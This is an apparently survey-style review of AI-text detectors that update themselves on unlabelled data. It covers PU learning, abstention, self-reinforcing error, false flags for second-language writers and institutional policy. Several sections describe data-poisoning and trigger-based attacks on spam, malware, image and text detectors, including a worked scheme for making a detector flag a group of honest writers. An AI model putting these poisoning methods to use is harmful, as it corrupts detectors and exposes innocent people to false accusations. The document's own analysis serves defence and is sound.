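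The most recent work also tightens the bounds on test error. When no classifier is perfect, the usual bound is the sum of three terms: the lowest possible training error, the lowest combined training and test error of any single classifier, and a measure of the shift. Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, showed that a different training objective removes the first term. The second term still depends on test labels that the operator doesn't have.

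Goldwasser and colleagues' method needs a complete batch, so it can't give instant verdicts. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) therefore studied examples that arrive one at a time. *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) largely settled how well a learner can do in this setting when the attacker has to choose the examples in advance. Over T examples, the learner can keep both its mistakes and its unnecessary abstentions to the order of √(dT). With d = 100 and a million examples, that is about 10,000 of each, ignoring constants. But the learner finds out the correct label after each prediction, whereas a detector's operator almost never finds out who wrote a text.

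### Flagging a text or declining to judge it

When a group of pool texts is unlike anything in the training data, PU learning flags the group as machine-written, while Rejectron abstains from classifying it.

PU learning gives the more useful answer if the group came from a new humanizer, but if it came from honest people with a new style, PU learning flags all their text as machine-written. Ren and colleagues' guarantee also covers any rewriting that some classifier can separate from human text, but it assumes that the human text in the pool is like the known human text. Rejectron's limit on errors doesn't need that assumption, so it still holds when human writing changes, although Rejectron may then abstain much more often.

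A school can't base an accusation on an abstention. If Rejectron abstained on all 200 rewritten texts in the pool of 10,000 and on 2% of the 9,000 human ones, 180 of the 380 abstentions would be on texts by honest writers. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that treating such cases as suspicious could do as much harm as misclassifying them. But if the school does nothing after an abstention, a student with a good humanizer escapes detection. Abstention helps only if the school has another way to check, such as a short conversation about the essay, and uses it without presuming guilt.

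A journal can more easily require that a manuscript pass the detector. It might send a manuscript that passes to review at once, and ask for drafts or a statement about AI use if the detector abstains. A humanizer that only produced abstentions would then not help its user. Honest authors with unfamiliar styles would also be asked for this material, and some groups might be asked much more often than others. Goldwasser and colleagues advise against using the method in place of collecting more representative training data.

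## Can the data the detector learns from be corrupted?

Most updating detectors learn from unlabelled texts, so bad data among those texts can change later verdicts on other people's writing. Rejectron is an exception because it uses unlabelled texts only to decide when to abstain. A detector that trains on its own guesses can reinforce its mistakes even without an attacker. An attacker can also poison the detector by submitting texts to change what it learns, without caring whether those texts get flagged. The detector may then learn to pass machine text, or to flag so much honest writing that the operator stops trusting it.

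The classic example of poisoning that makes a detector block legitimate messages comes from spam filtering. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson and colleagues (2008) studied SpamBayes, which learns from a user's past email how strongly each word suggests spam. The attacker sent emails full of words common in ordinary correspondence, and the user trained the filter on them as spam. The filter then blocked so much legitimate mail that it became useless, even when the attacker controlled only 1% of the training messages. The user then has to search the spam folder for real mail or turn the filter off and let all the spam in. Checking the labels wouldn't have helped, because the attack emails really were spam.

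### Detectors that learn from their own mistakes

Malware detection provides useful evidence about self-reinforcing error because researchers can often establish later which programs were malicious. *DroidEvolver* (2019) introduced an Android malware detector that updates itself without true labels. Five simple classifiers vote on each app, and the system then uses its own verdict as a training label, called a pseudo-label.

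According to *ActDroid* (2024), DroidEvolver's developers used 33,294 harmless apps and 34,722 malicious ones, so 51% of the apps were malware. Kan and colleagues (2021) re-tested the system with a more realistic mix. *ADAPT* (Alam, Piplai and Rastogi, 2025) reports that its performance dropped suddenly and severely as it trained on its own errors. Kan and colleagues' improved version, DroidEvolver++, also deteriorated quickly when it had only pseudo-labels to learn from.

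The share of malware determines how many of the detector's "malware" pseudo-labels are wrong. Suppose a detector catches 90% of malware and wrongly flags 5% of harmless apps. If half of 10,000 apps are malicious, it flags 4,500 malicious apps and 250 harmless ones, so about 5% of its "malware" labels are wrong. If only 4% are malicious, it flags 360 malicious apps and 480 harmless ones, so about 57% of those labels are wrong. A text detector that trained on its own verdicts would have the same problem if most of the text were human-written.

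Alam and colleagues compared several self-updating detectors with detectors that never update, using five collections of files in date order. These are some of their F1 scores, out of 100. XGBoost is a standard classifier built from decision trees, and ADAPT is their own updating method.

| Collection | XGBoost, never updated | DroidEvolver++ | XGBoost with ADAPT | XGBoost, retrained on true labels |
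|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin (Android) | 44.9 | 34.7 | 57.1 | 68.3 |
| APIGraph (Android) | 66.5 | 42.3 | 73.2 | 85.5 |
| BODMAS (Windows) | 99.2 | 90.8 | 99.6 | 99.6 |
| EMBER (Windows) | 92.3 | 76.9 | 93.5 | 93.1 |
| PDF files | 97.9 | 60.8 | 98.6 | 99.2 |

On all five, DroidEvolver++ did worse than the XGBoost detector that never updated. Part of the gap comes from its simpler classifiers. *MORPH* (2024) ran DroidEvolver++ with and without its updates and found that updating lowered its F1 score by a further 2.65%. The updates therefore did some harm, but much less than the full gap in the table.

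The worst failure in Alam and colleagues' tests was that of Adaptive Random Forest, another self-updating method, which ended up flagging 92% of the harmless files in EMBER, compared with 3.5% for an ordinary random forest that never updated. Like DroidEvolver++, Adaptive Random Forest doesn't go back to its original labelled data when it updates. On EMBER and the PDF files, these two methods scored between 30 and 77, while two methods that kept the original data scored between 87 and 97. This difference is encouraging for positive-unlabelled (PU) learning, which returns to the same known human text at every update.

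ADAPT also keeps the original labelled data. It uses the detector's verdict on a file as a label only if the detector's confidence passes a threshold, which is set separately for malware and harmless files. Malware changes faster, so the detector tends to be less confident about it, and a single strict threshold would exclude much of the new malware. ADAPT adjusts both thresholds to the detector's average confidence. It also trains on blends of two examples with blended labels, which makes the confidence scores a better guide to accuracy.

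ADAPT improved XGBoost on every collection, but it could also increase the share of harmless files wrongly flagged. On APIGraph, XGBoost's false-positive rate rose from 0.97% to 2.26%, although on Drebin it fell from 0.66% to 0.24%. For four of the five collections, Alam and colleagues also chose ADAPT's settings using labelled files from the weeks or months after the training period. A text detector's operator would rarely have such labels.

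*LFreeDA* (2025), a method for detecting Windows malware, avoids repeated self-training because inaccurate labels can accumulate from round to round. Its pseudo-labels come from a model trained on both the old labelled files and the new unlabelled ones. This is closer to PU learning, where the unlabelled data helps train the classifier before the classifier labels it.

Learning from pseudo-labels works best when the data change gradually. Alam and colleagues illustrate this with two groups of points that slowly rotate. A fixed boundary eventually misclassifies most of the points, but a model that retrains on its own predictions at each step can follow them, because most of those predictions are still correct. A new humanizer can change machine text abruptly, so most of the detector's first pseudo-labels for that text may be wrong.

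Self-reinforcing error can also take a long time to appear. One method in Alam and colleagues' comparison, Insomnia, stayed fairly stable on APIGraph for two years before its performance fell sharply. Ren and colleagues' rewriting game has three rounds of updates, which is too few to rule out a similar decline in a text detector.

### Attacks on models that adapt to images

The best experimental evidence on poisoning at test time comes from image classifiers. *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* (Wu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) showed that malicious images could change a model's prediction for an untouched image in the same batch. The attacker knew the model's parameters and could see other users' images, as a malicious insider might. The attacker could submit any valid images, and succeeded if the model gave a chosen image from another user a particular wrong label.

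Wu and colleagues tested six adaptation methods, including Tent, with 200 images per batch. The ranges in this table show how often the attack succeeded across the six methods:

| Malicious share of the batch | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | not reported | not reported | 58–81% |
| 5% | 23–26% | 26–47% | 93–99% |
| 10% | 46–55% | 72–94% | 100% |
| 20% | 83–93% | over 99% | not reported |

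The attack worked mainly through normalisation statistics. These are computed over the whole batch, so a few extreme images can shift the results for all the others. In another test, the attacker tried to cause as many errors as possible. Making 10% of the images malicious raised Tent's error rate on the other ImageNet-C images from 45% to 75%.

Su, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, argued that such results overstate the danger. Their attacker knew the original model but not its updated parameters, couldn't see other users' images, and had to submit malicious images while the model was in use. Every query counted towards the attacker's limit. Wu and colleagues' attack, adapted to these conditions, raised Tent's error rate on CIFAR-10-C only from 19.7% to 26.0%.

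Su and colleagues then designed stronger attacks for the same conditions, one of which raised Tent's error rate to 73.9%. The model's error rate was 43.8% without updates, so poisoning had turned a useful update into a harmful one. But the error rate of CoTTA, which changes the model more cautiously, rose only from 16.5% to 18.3% under the worst of seven attacks, which was still much lower than without updates. Even without malicious images, Tent did worse on CIFAR-100-C than the model that never updated, with an error rate of 60% compared with 46%.

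The attacker in these tests had a realistic level of knowledge but submitted a less realistic share of the data. *Sample-Wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-Time Adaptation* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) reports that Su and colleagues' set-up gave the attacker half of the images. Few people could supply half of a large text detector's pool.

Nguyen and Nguyen studied an attack that is harder to notice. The model misclassifies only images that carry a certain mark, called a trigger, and classifies other images almost normally. The attacker knows the original model, but not the adaptation method or other people's images. When the attacker supplied half of each batch, the model gave the attacker's chosen label to between 79% and 96% of marked CIFAR-10-C images, depending on the trigger and adaptation method. The attack barely changed the overall mix of predicted labels, so an operator who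 monitored only that mix would probably miss it.

The attack succeeded less often when the attacker supplied a smaller share of the data. Its average success rate was about 60% when the share varied evenly between 10% and 50%, and about 38% when the share was usually close to 10%. Nguyen and Nguyen acknowledge that very small shares remain a limitation.

Much of this doesn't apply directly to text. DistilBERT, the model in Ren and colleagues' detectors, normalises each text separately, so one person's text can't change the result for another's through batch statistics. The image attackers also relied on small, precisely calculated changes to colour values, which have no close equivalent in writing. And to supply 5% of the data, an attacker needs 10 images in a batch of 200 but 1,000 texts in a pool of 20,000.

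Two lessons do carry over. When a detector learns from shared data, one person's submissions can affect the verdicts on everyone else's, and the effect lasts at least until the next update. An attack can also be narrow enough to leave the overall figures unchanged. Attacks that misdirect parameter updates are most relevant to text detectors that learn from their own confidence or from a side task such as predicting hidden words, because those updates include no text known to be human-written that could correct them.

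### Poisoning a detector that has known human text

In the rewriting game, Ren and colleagues' agent tried only to get its own text accepted, so the results provide no direct evidence about poisoning. The analysis of the PU rule below uses hypothetical numbers.

The rule has the detector pass as little of the pool as it can without flagging a set of known human texts, and an attacker can't change that set. If a humanizer's style never occurs in human writing, submitting more text in that style only makes the detector more likely to flag it. Decoys in other styles don't help much either, because the original texts are still in the pool and flagging them still reduces how much of it passes.

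Decoys could do more damage by distorting the estimate of how much of the pool is human. Suppose a pool has 9,000 human texts and 1,000 machine texts, and the operator estimates the human share from a top bin that contains 30% of the human texts (2,700) and no machine texts. An attacker then adds 300 machine texts that score as very human. The top bin now holds 3,000 of 10,300 texts, or 29.1%, and dividing by 30% gives an estimated human share of 97%, when the true share is 87%. The operator would train on only about 300 texts as machine-written instead of 1,300, and could set aside most of the real attack text as human.

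A good classifier would limit this damage. If it separated the other texts well, the operator could use a wider bin containing 80% of human writing, and the estimate would be 91%. Decoys that shared a style would also tend to lose their high scores, because that style would be unusually common in the pool. To avoid this, the attacker would have to spread the decoys across many kinds of human writing.

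An attacker could make the detector pass machine text more directly by getting that text into the human collection. If the operator keeps the collection current by adding recent web pages, and some came from a humanizer, the strict rule requires the detector to pass that style. A relaxed rule that allows 1% false positives would let the detector flag the style, but the flagged pages would count toward the 1%. The protection from PU learning therefore depends on how good the evidence is that people wrote the "known human" texts.

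An attacker can more easily make the detector flag honest writers. Suppose that 0.5% of human texts share a distinctive style, perhaps because their writers learned English in the same place. The pool of 10,000 then contains 45 of these texts. The operator allows the detector to flag 1% of known human text. Flagging this whole style would use half of that allowance, and 45 fewer pool texts would pass. Flagging any other style of the same size with no machine text would give the same reduction, so the rule does not favour this one.

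Now suppose an attacker submits 200 machine texts that closely imitate the style. Flagging that style would reduce the number of texts that pass by 245, making it one of the best uses of the allowance. The detector could learn to flag everyone in the group while staying within the 1% limit. The attacker needs to supply only about 2% of the pool and doesn't care that the detector flags all 200 texts.

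As in the spam case, the detector would have learned a real pattern, since 200 of the 245 texts in that style, or 82%, are machine-written while the attack lasts. When the attack stops, the detector keeps flagging the style, and every flag is then a false accusation. If the operator keeps old machine text in the pool to catch attackers who return to earlier styles, the poisoned texts stay in the pool too.

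The attack would fail if the detector found another feature that separated the imitations from the group's own writing. A strict rule that passes all known human text would also protect the group if that text included enough of the group's writing. With too little, the detector might flag the group's writing even without an attacker.

### Defences and what they cost

The simplest protection is to reduce the influence of unusual inputs. Wu and colleagues gave 60% of the weight to the normalisation statistics from training and 40% to those from the current batch. With a model already adversarially trained, this cut the attack's success rate on ImageNet-C to about 20% when a tenth of the batch was malicious. Accuracy on ordinary corrupted images fell only when the training statistics had more than 60% of the weight. But some attacks still worked when the attacker supplied more images.

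Another approach, MedBN, uses medians instead of averages, because a few extreme values can't move a median far. It helped only a little against Nguyen and Nguyen's attack. For one kind of trigger on CIFAR-10-C, it reduced the attack's success rate from 90–96% to 77–84%.

For text, this kind of robustness conflicts with the purpose of updating. A method that ignores small, unusual groups of texts would also ignore the output of a new humanizer that produced 1% of submissions. The detector would adapt only once the humanizer had become common, and until then the humanizer's texts would pass as human.

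Su and colleagues tested other defences by adding them to a simple method that, like Tent, makes predictions more confident. They tried two attacks on CIFAR-10-C, one with images that left the model uncertain and one with images that it misclassified confidently. The model's error rates on other people's images were as follows:

| Defences | Uncertain images | Confident images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.9% | 54.1% |
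| Ignore uncertain images | 35.9% | 46.2% |
| Also require consistent predictions on altered copies | 20.1% | 24.0% |
| Also average the model over time | 19.8% | 20.2% |

Ignoring images the model was uncertain about was a weak defence against Nguyen and Nguyen's attack, because their malicious images left the model more certain than ordinary images did and so passed the filter. In text detection, the filter could also slow learning, since a detector may be least certain about texts from a new humanizer.

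Averaging the model over time slows each change. Su and colleagues used a setting that keeps 99.9% of the old average at each update, so a lasting change takes about 693 updates to reach half its full effect. A detector that updated on batches of 64 sentences would get to that point after about 44,000 sentences. One that retrained daily would need almost two years, so its operator would have to choose a much faster setting.

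Slow averaging also gives only partial protection. CoTTA, which uses it, cut the success rate of Nguyen and Nguyen's attack to about 13%, but a simple change to the malicious images raised it to about 41%.

Some defences undo updates instead of slowing them. Su and colleagues reset a random 1% of the model's parameters to their original values at each step. Used alone, this lowered the error rate from 73.9% to 50.7% under one attack and from 54.1% to 29.7% under the other. But resetting also erases what the model has correctly learned. After 69 updates, about half of the parameters would have been reset at least once.

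An operator who retrains a PU detector from scratch has a simpler option, which is to keep every release and its training texts, return to an earlier release if something goes wrong, and retrain without the suspicious texts. The correction is quick, but someone has to notice the problem first, and the earlier release may miss text from humanizers that later releases learned to detect.

Limiting how many texts each account can contribute would make poisoning harder. With a limit of five, the 200 imitations in the example would require 40 accounts. Getting that many would be difficult at a university that verifies its users, but fairly easy on a website with free accounts. The operator would also lose genuine data. If the limit halved the number of useful texts entering the pool from a new humanizer, collecting enough of them would take twice as long.

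The closest experimental evidence comes from federated learning, in which participants train on their own data and share only changes to the model. In *FedPoisonTTP*, Iftee, Hasan and colleagues (2025) studied an attacker who controlled one or a few participants, joined only some rounds, and kept each change to the model within a normal size. They report that this attacker could still substantially lower the other participants' performance. The tests used images, but the result is a warning for schools that might pool what their detectors learn, because limiting the size of each contribution doesn't make it safe.

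Operators can also test each update on trusted texts before releasing it. Nelson and colleagues proposed a similar defence for spam filters, which measures how each new training email affects the filter's accuracy on known messages and rejects emails that do too much harm. It worked against an attack that blocked legitimate mail in general, but not against one aimed at a particular future email, because the damage didn't show up in the test messages. A trigger like Nguyen and Nguyen's would go undetected for the same reason, unless some of the trusted texts happened to contain it.

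A check set for a text detector would also have to measure how often the detector flags human texts from each group. If the operator resets the threshold after each update so that the detector flags 1% of all trusted human texts, the overall rate will look normal even when the detector flags everyone in a small group. Fifty trusted texts from that group would reveal the problem. Scoring them takes little time, but the operator has to know which groups to check and obtain recent texts that people in those groups certainly wrote.

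Investigating suspicious texts before training on them delays the detector's updates. The university in the earlier example receives 50 texts a day from a new humanizer, so holding every text for a week before adding it to the pool would let about 350 more humanized texts pass.

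## Who is wrongly flagged by a detector that updates itself?

An updating detector can flag honest writers even when nobody has tampered with its data. Positive-unlabelled (PU) learning picks out text that is common in the unlabelled pool but missing from the collection of known human text, and some honest writing fits that description.

Suppose the collection of known human texts ends in 2021, and 180 of the 9,000 human texts in a pool of 10,000 are in a style that has spread since then. A classifier that makes no mistakes passes 90% of the pool. One that also flags the new style passes 88.2%, and still passes every text in the collection. The PU rule favours the second classifier because it passes less of the pool, even though it wrongly flags all 180 texts. More unlabelled text wouldn't help, because the new style would still be missing from the collection.

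The collection becomes more out of date every year, because newer internet text may be machine-written. Ren and colleagues discussed the problem with prominent companies in the field and know of no solution except paying people to write. They add that paid writing will also differ from human writing in general.

### Ten years of scientific abstracts

To measure how often a detector flags recent human writing, researchers need recent texts that people certainly wrote. Ren and colleagues avoided this difficulty by supposing that language models had become widespread just after 2010. They trained a fixed detector on 2,500 human abstracts from 2010 and 2,500 machine-written ones, then tested it on abstracts from every second year up to 2020. All the human abstracts in the test were old enough to be genuine. The updating detectors also received an unlabelled pool from each test year, half of it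 human-written. These are the shares of human sentences that each detector passed:

| | 2010 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed detector | 85.9% | 73.4% |
| PU learning | 90.2% | 89.8% |
| PNU learning (adds labelled human text from 2010) | 91.1% | 85.9% |

The fixed detector's false-positive rate nearly doubled, from 14.1% to 26.6%. Its scores for machine text stayed fairly stable over the decade, so an operator who monitored only the share of machine text it caught would have missed this increase. The experiment doesn't separate changes in how scientists write from changes in what they write about, but either could affect a detector in use.

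Drift also distorts estimates of how much machine writing a whole collection contains. Many studies make these estimates with a method by Weixin Liang and colleagues, which uses the frequencies of words and phrases. After training on text from 2010, the method attributed 2.3% of the sentences in human abstracts from 2010 to language models, and 15.1% of those from 2020. The true figure for both years is close to zero.

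The updating detectors did better partly because Ren and colleagues reversed the usual roles and made machine text the known class. A developer can always produce up-to-date machine text by having a language model rewrite this year's abstracts. The rewrites are machine text even if a machine also wrote some of the originals. The detector then treats any text in the pool that doesn't resemble known machine text as human, so it doesn't flag new human styles.

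This protection has a price. The PU detector caught less machine text than the fixed detector did. It would also be weak against a new humanizer, because the choice of known class determines what PU learning tends to do with any new kind of text, whoever wrote it:

| Known class | New human style | New humanizer |
|---|---|---|
| Human text | Flags it | Flags it |
| Machine text | Passes it | Passes it |

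The 99% AI recall in the rewriting game and the steady human recall in this experiment therefore come from detectors trained in opposite ways. Neither detector was tested on a new humanizer and new human writing together. PNU learning might be a compromise, but its human recall fell by about five percentage points, probably because its human examples were ten years old.

Large commercial detectors may be less affected by drift. Ren and colleagues trained detectors on data from 2020 and applied them to abstracts from 2023 and 2025. The fixed detectors estimated a rise in machine writing more than three times as large as the PU detector did. The estimate from Pangram, a commercial detector, was close to the PU detector's. The true share is unknown, though, so both could be wrong.

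The same uncertainty affects comparisons between subjects. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Pangram flagged 26.6% of theology abstracts from 2023 to 2025 but only 2.1% of chemistry abstracts. The difference could be because theologians use language models more than chemists do, or because their honest writing has moved further from Pangram's human examples.

### When the subject changes

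Human writing can also be missing from the collection because it is about something else. In five tests on the RAID benchmark, Ren and colleagues trained detectors with human text of one type and tested them on another. Here the updating detector used human text as its known class, as it had in the rewriting game. The table shows the share of human texts that each detector passed:

| Change of text type | Fixed detector | Updating detector |
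|---|---|---|
| Abstracts to news | 13% | 14% |
| Reviews to Reddit posts | 11% | 13% |
| News to recipes | 10% | 65% |
| Reddit posts to reviews | 12% | 66% |
| Books to abstracts | 24% | 67% |

Updating helped in three of the five cases, but even then the detector wrongly flagged about a third of the human texts. In the other two, it flagged more than 85% of them.

Much of this comes from how Ren and colleagues built the pool, which combined human texts of the old type with machine texts of the new type. In the first test, every news article in the pool was machine-written, so the detector could separate the two classes just by recognising news.

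A real pool would also contain news articles written by people, but this alone might not solve the problem. If the labelled human collection still contained only abstracts, flagging all news would reduce the share of the pool that passed without flagging any text known to be human. The operator would need news articles known to be written by people.

A modest number of human-written articles might be enough to show the operator how far to raise the threshold, even if there were too few for retraining, because the updating detector still ranked the texts fairly well. In both of the worst cases its AUC was 0.86, compared with 0.71 and 0.61 for the fixed detector. It usually gave a machine-written news article a higher score than a human one, but it also scored most human articles above the threshold of 0.5.

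### How many flags are correct?

Ren and colleagues' main result also implies many false accusations if most writers are honest. In the last round of the rewriting game, the updating detector caught 99.0% of AI sentences with a balanced accuracy of 94.4%, which implies that it wrongly flagged 10.2% of human sentences.

Suppose machines wrote 5% of the 10,000 sentences an operator receives. The detector would correctly flag 495 of the 500 machine-written sentences and wrongly flag 969 of the 9,500 human ones, so only 34% of its flags would be correct. The next table shows the share of correct flags for other proportions of machine-written sentences, and for a detector with the same AI recall but a false-positive rate of 1%.

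| Machine-written share | 10.2% false positives | 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91% | 99% |
| 25% | 76% | 97% |
| 5% | 34% | 84% |
| 1% | 9% | 50% |

Half of the test set was machine-written, as in the first row. The same detector would look much worse at a school where few students use language models.

The last column is optimistic, because a higher threshold would also reduce AI recall. But an operator who wants reliable flags can accept a large loss of recall. If recall fell to 50% at a false-positive rate of 1%, and machines wrote 5% of the sentences, 72% of flags would still be correct, about twice the share at the original threshold. Measuring recall after every update, at a fixed false-positive rate of 1% or lower, would show whether an operator could use the detector to judge individuals.

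Judging a whole essay by combining the results for its sentences could reduce the errors. If the detector wrongly flagged each human sentence 10.2% of the time, independently of the others, it would flag more than half of a ten-sentence human text only about once in 6,000 times. Real errors aren't independent, because a person's sentences share a style. If one of a writer's sentences is wrongly flagged, the others are more likely to be too, so the same people can be misjudged repeatedly.

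Attack of the Fanboy's *How accurate are AI detectors in academic misconduct cases* reports that Pangram gives a false-positive rate of 0.0041% for Pangram 4, or about one false flag in 24,000 documents. At that rate, a university could check 9,500 human essays and expect less than one false flag. But a small group of students could have a far higher rate without changing the average much.

### People who write alike

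Updating detectors treat repetition across texts as evidence of machine writing, but people also write alike when they follow templates, use phrases they learned in language courses, or keep to the conventions of their field. The review *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) describes research in which detectors were especially likely to flag literature reviews, presumably because these are formal and formulaic.

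The best-known evidence of bias concerns people writing in a second language. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) describes a 2023 experiment in which detectors wrongly flagged more than half of a set of essays from TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, but almost none of the essays by American eighth-graders. Using ChatGPT to make the TOEFL essays' vocabulary sound more native reduced the false flags, while simplifying the vocabulary of the American essays increased them. The detectors were apparently responding to word choice, which differs between the groups.

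Not all newer detectors have this bias. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, ran GPTZero on essays from nearly 7,500 applications to an American master's programme. GPTZero flagged almost none of the essays from the three admissions cycles before ChatGPT could have had much influence. Isley and colleagues found no sign of a higher false-positive rate for international applicants or for those who had taken an English test.

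Other detectors still make many mistakes on second-language writing. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) tested 13 openly available detectors on manuscripts by non-native speakers, before and after professional editing. On the unedited manuscripts from 2018 to 2022, false-positive rates ranged from 0.0% for Binoculars to 100.0% for a simple method based on how predictable each word is. Human editing raised Fast-DetectGPT's rate from 25.2% to 31.6% but lowered MAGE's from 16.7% to 7.6%. Jeong works for the company that edited the manuscripts, and the study has no comparison group of native speakers. It still shows that a change in style alone can change a verdict in either direction.

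There is less evidence about autistic writers. Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, compared about 60,000 Reddit posts from autism forums and general forums. Their detector, which OpenAI released in 2019 to recognise GPT-2, flagged 1.9% of the posts from autism forums and 1.5% of the others. The difference is small, and they had to infer who was autistic from where people posted.

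These studies all tested fixed detectors. With PU learning, the risk to a group should depend mainly on how common its style is in the pool compared with the human collection. Suppose the operator allows the detector to flag 1% of known human text. If a group's style makes up 0.2% of the collection but 3% of the pool, flagging the whole group would use only a fifth of that allowance and remove 300 texts from a pool of 10,000. An attacker could create such an imbalance deliberately, but so could a university that admits more international students than it did when it assembled the collection, without intending to.

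Uniform writing increases the risk of false flags because one simple rule can flag all of it. If a department introduces a template for lab reports and 300 students use it in the same week, the pool gains a large cluster of texts unlike anything in the collection. A popular new humanizer would produce the same pattern.

The operator can easily deal with the template by removing its standard wording before running the detector on the reports. To protect second-language writers, the operator needs recent samples of their writing, perhaps from supervised exams. Students write differently under time pressure, so exam scripts are an imperfect substitute for essays, but they would at least give the detector examples of the group's vocabulary and grammar.

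It is harder to say whether a detector wrongly flags people who write their own text and then polish it with a language model. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* used a model to improve the prose of published abstracts from 2023 to 2025. Pangram flagged 80% of the results and GPTZero flagged 48%. Whether those flags are mistakes depends on the institution's rules. An updating detector has no access to those rules, and polished text might well form a distinctive group in its pool.

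### Verdicts that change between updates

With a detector that updates itself, the same student essay could pass on Monday and fail on Friday because of what other people submitted in between. The student usually can't see the texts that changed the result.

This makes an accusation hard to contest. An education consultant quoted in The Independent's *What happens when students are falsely accused of cheating using AI?* says misconduct cases at American universities often take weeks or months. A detector that updates daily would change 56 times in eight weeks. The operator would have to keep the exact version and threshold used for the original score so that anyone could reproduce it. Even then, explaining the verdict might mean disclosing other students' work.

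If the latest version of the detector passes an essay that an earlier version flagged, the university has to decide which verdict to use. The new verdict may rest on better data, or an attacker may have corrupted the update. The university could reasonably treat any disagreement between versions as a sign that the evidence is weak.

Rechecking old essays after each update helps catch early users of a new humanizer, but it also gives the detector more chances to wrongly flag a human essay. Suppose each update newly flags 0.1% of the human essays that had passed every earlier check. After 100 updates, the detector would have flagged 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%, of human essays at least once. Its false-positive rate on any single day could still be 1% if the updates also cleared some essays flagged earlier.

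The detector may also have trained on the disputed essay. If the essay's guessed label was "machine-written", the detector may have memorised that label, so a high score afterwards is not independent evidence. To avoid this, an operator could split the pool in two, train a detector on each half, and score each text with the detector that did not train on it. That would double the training time and leave each detector with fewer examples of a new humanizer.

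Appeals could in principle supply the recent labelled text that operators lack. When a student proves authorship with drafts, the operator could add the essay to the human collection with the student's permission. Admissions of guilt are less reliable. Black Enterprise's *LSU Community Is In Shambles Due To AI ‘Cheating’ Allegations* quotes a student at Louisiana State University who admitted to using AI rather than appeal, because an appeal would have delayed grades she needed for a scholarship. If such an admission is false, labelling the essay as machine-written could train the detector to flag similar human writing.

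### What institutions do with a flag

Some universities have decided to give a detector's output little or no weight. A committee at MIT (2026) advised instructors in August against relying on detectors, partly because this reliance encourages students to use stronger humanizers. It also warned that detectors may mistake the work of non-native speakers and neurodivergent students for machine writing. MIT's disciplinary committee doesn't consider a detector's output sufficient evidence on its own. *AI Detection Tools in Higher Education* (2026), from a committee at Boise State University, recommends against adopting detectors at all or using their output as evidence of misconduct.

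Others allow detectors a limited role. The University of Chicago's *Navigating Academic Integrity in the AI Landscape* says that Pangram may provide supporting information in a transparent process led by people. Pangram and Turnitin, another detector company, take a similar position, according to Attack of the Fanboy. Pangram advises teachers to discuss a high score with the student and look for other evidence.

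Some schools are less cautious in practice. In a poll cited by The Independent, 43% of American teachers of grades 6 to 12 said they had used detectors in the 2024/25 school year. Black Enterprise reports that a Louisiana State student received a failing grade after her professor concluded that an assignment was "93% AI written". In *Senior at UH Downtown prevails after being accused of handing in assignments*, Wallace (2026) reports that a University of Houston-Downtown student successfully appealed an F for suspected AI use.

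People still guess which essays are machine-written when they don't use a detector. The admissions office that Isley and colleagues studied didn't screen essays with one, but its staff gave lower ratings to essays they believed were machine-written. Measured against GPTZero's verdicts, the staff's guesses had an AUC of only 0.70. Some applicants who wrote their own essays may therefore have received lower ratings because of a wrong guess, with no detector score to challenge.

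MIT suggests evidence that doesn't depend on a detector, such as a document's version history. If the history shows an essay appearing within minutes when similar work usually takes hours, the instructor has a specific reason to ask questions. An updating detector could help instructors choose which students to talk to, but at the error rates in the 5% example, a person would still have written about two out of three flagged sentences.
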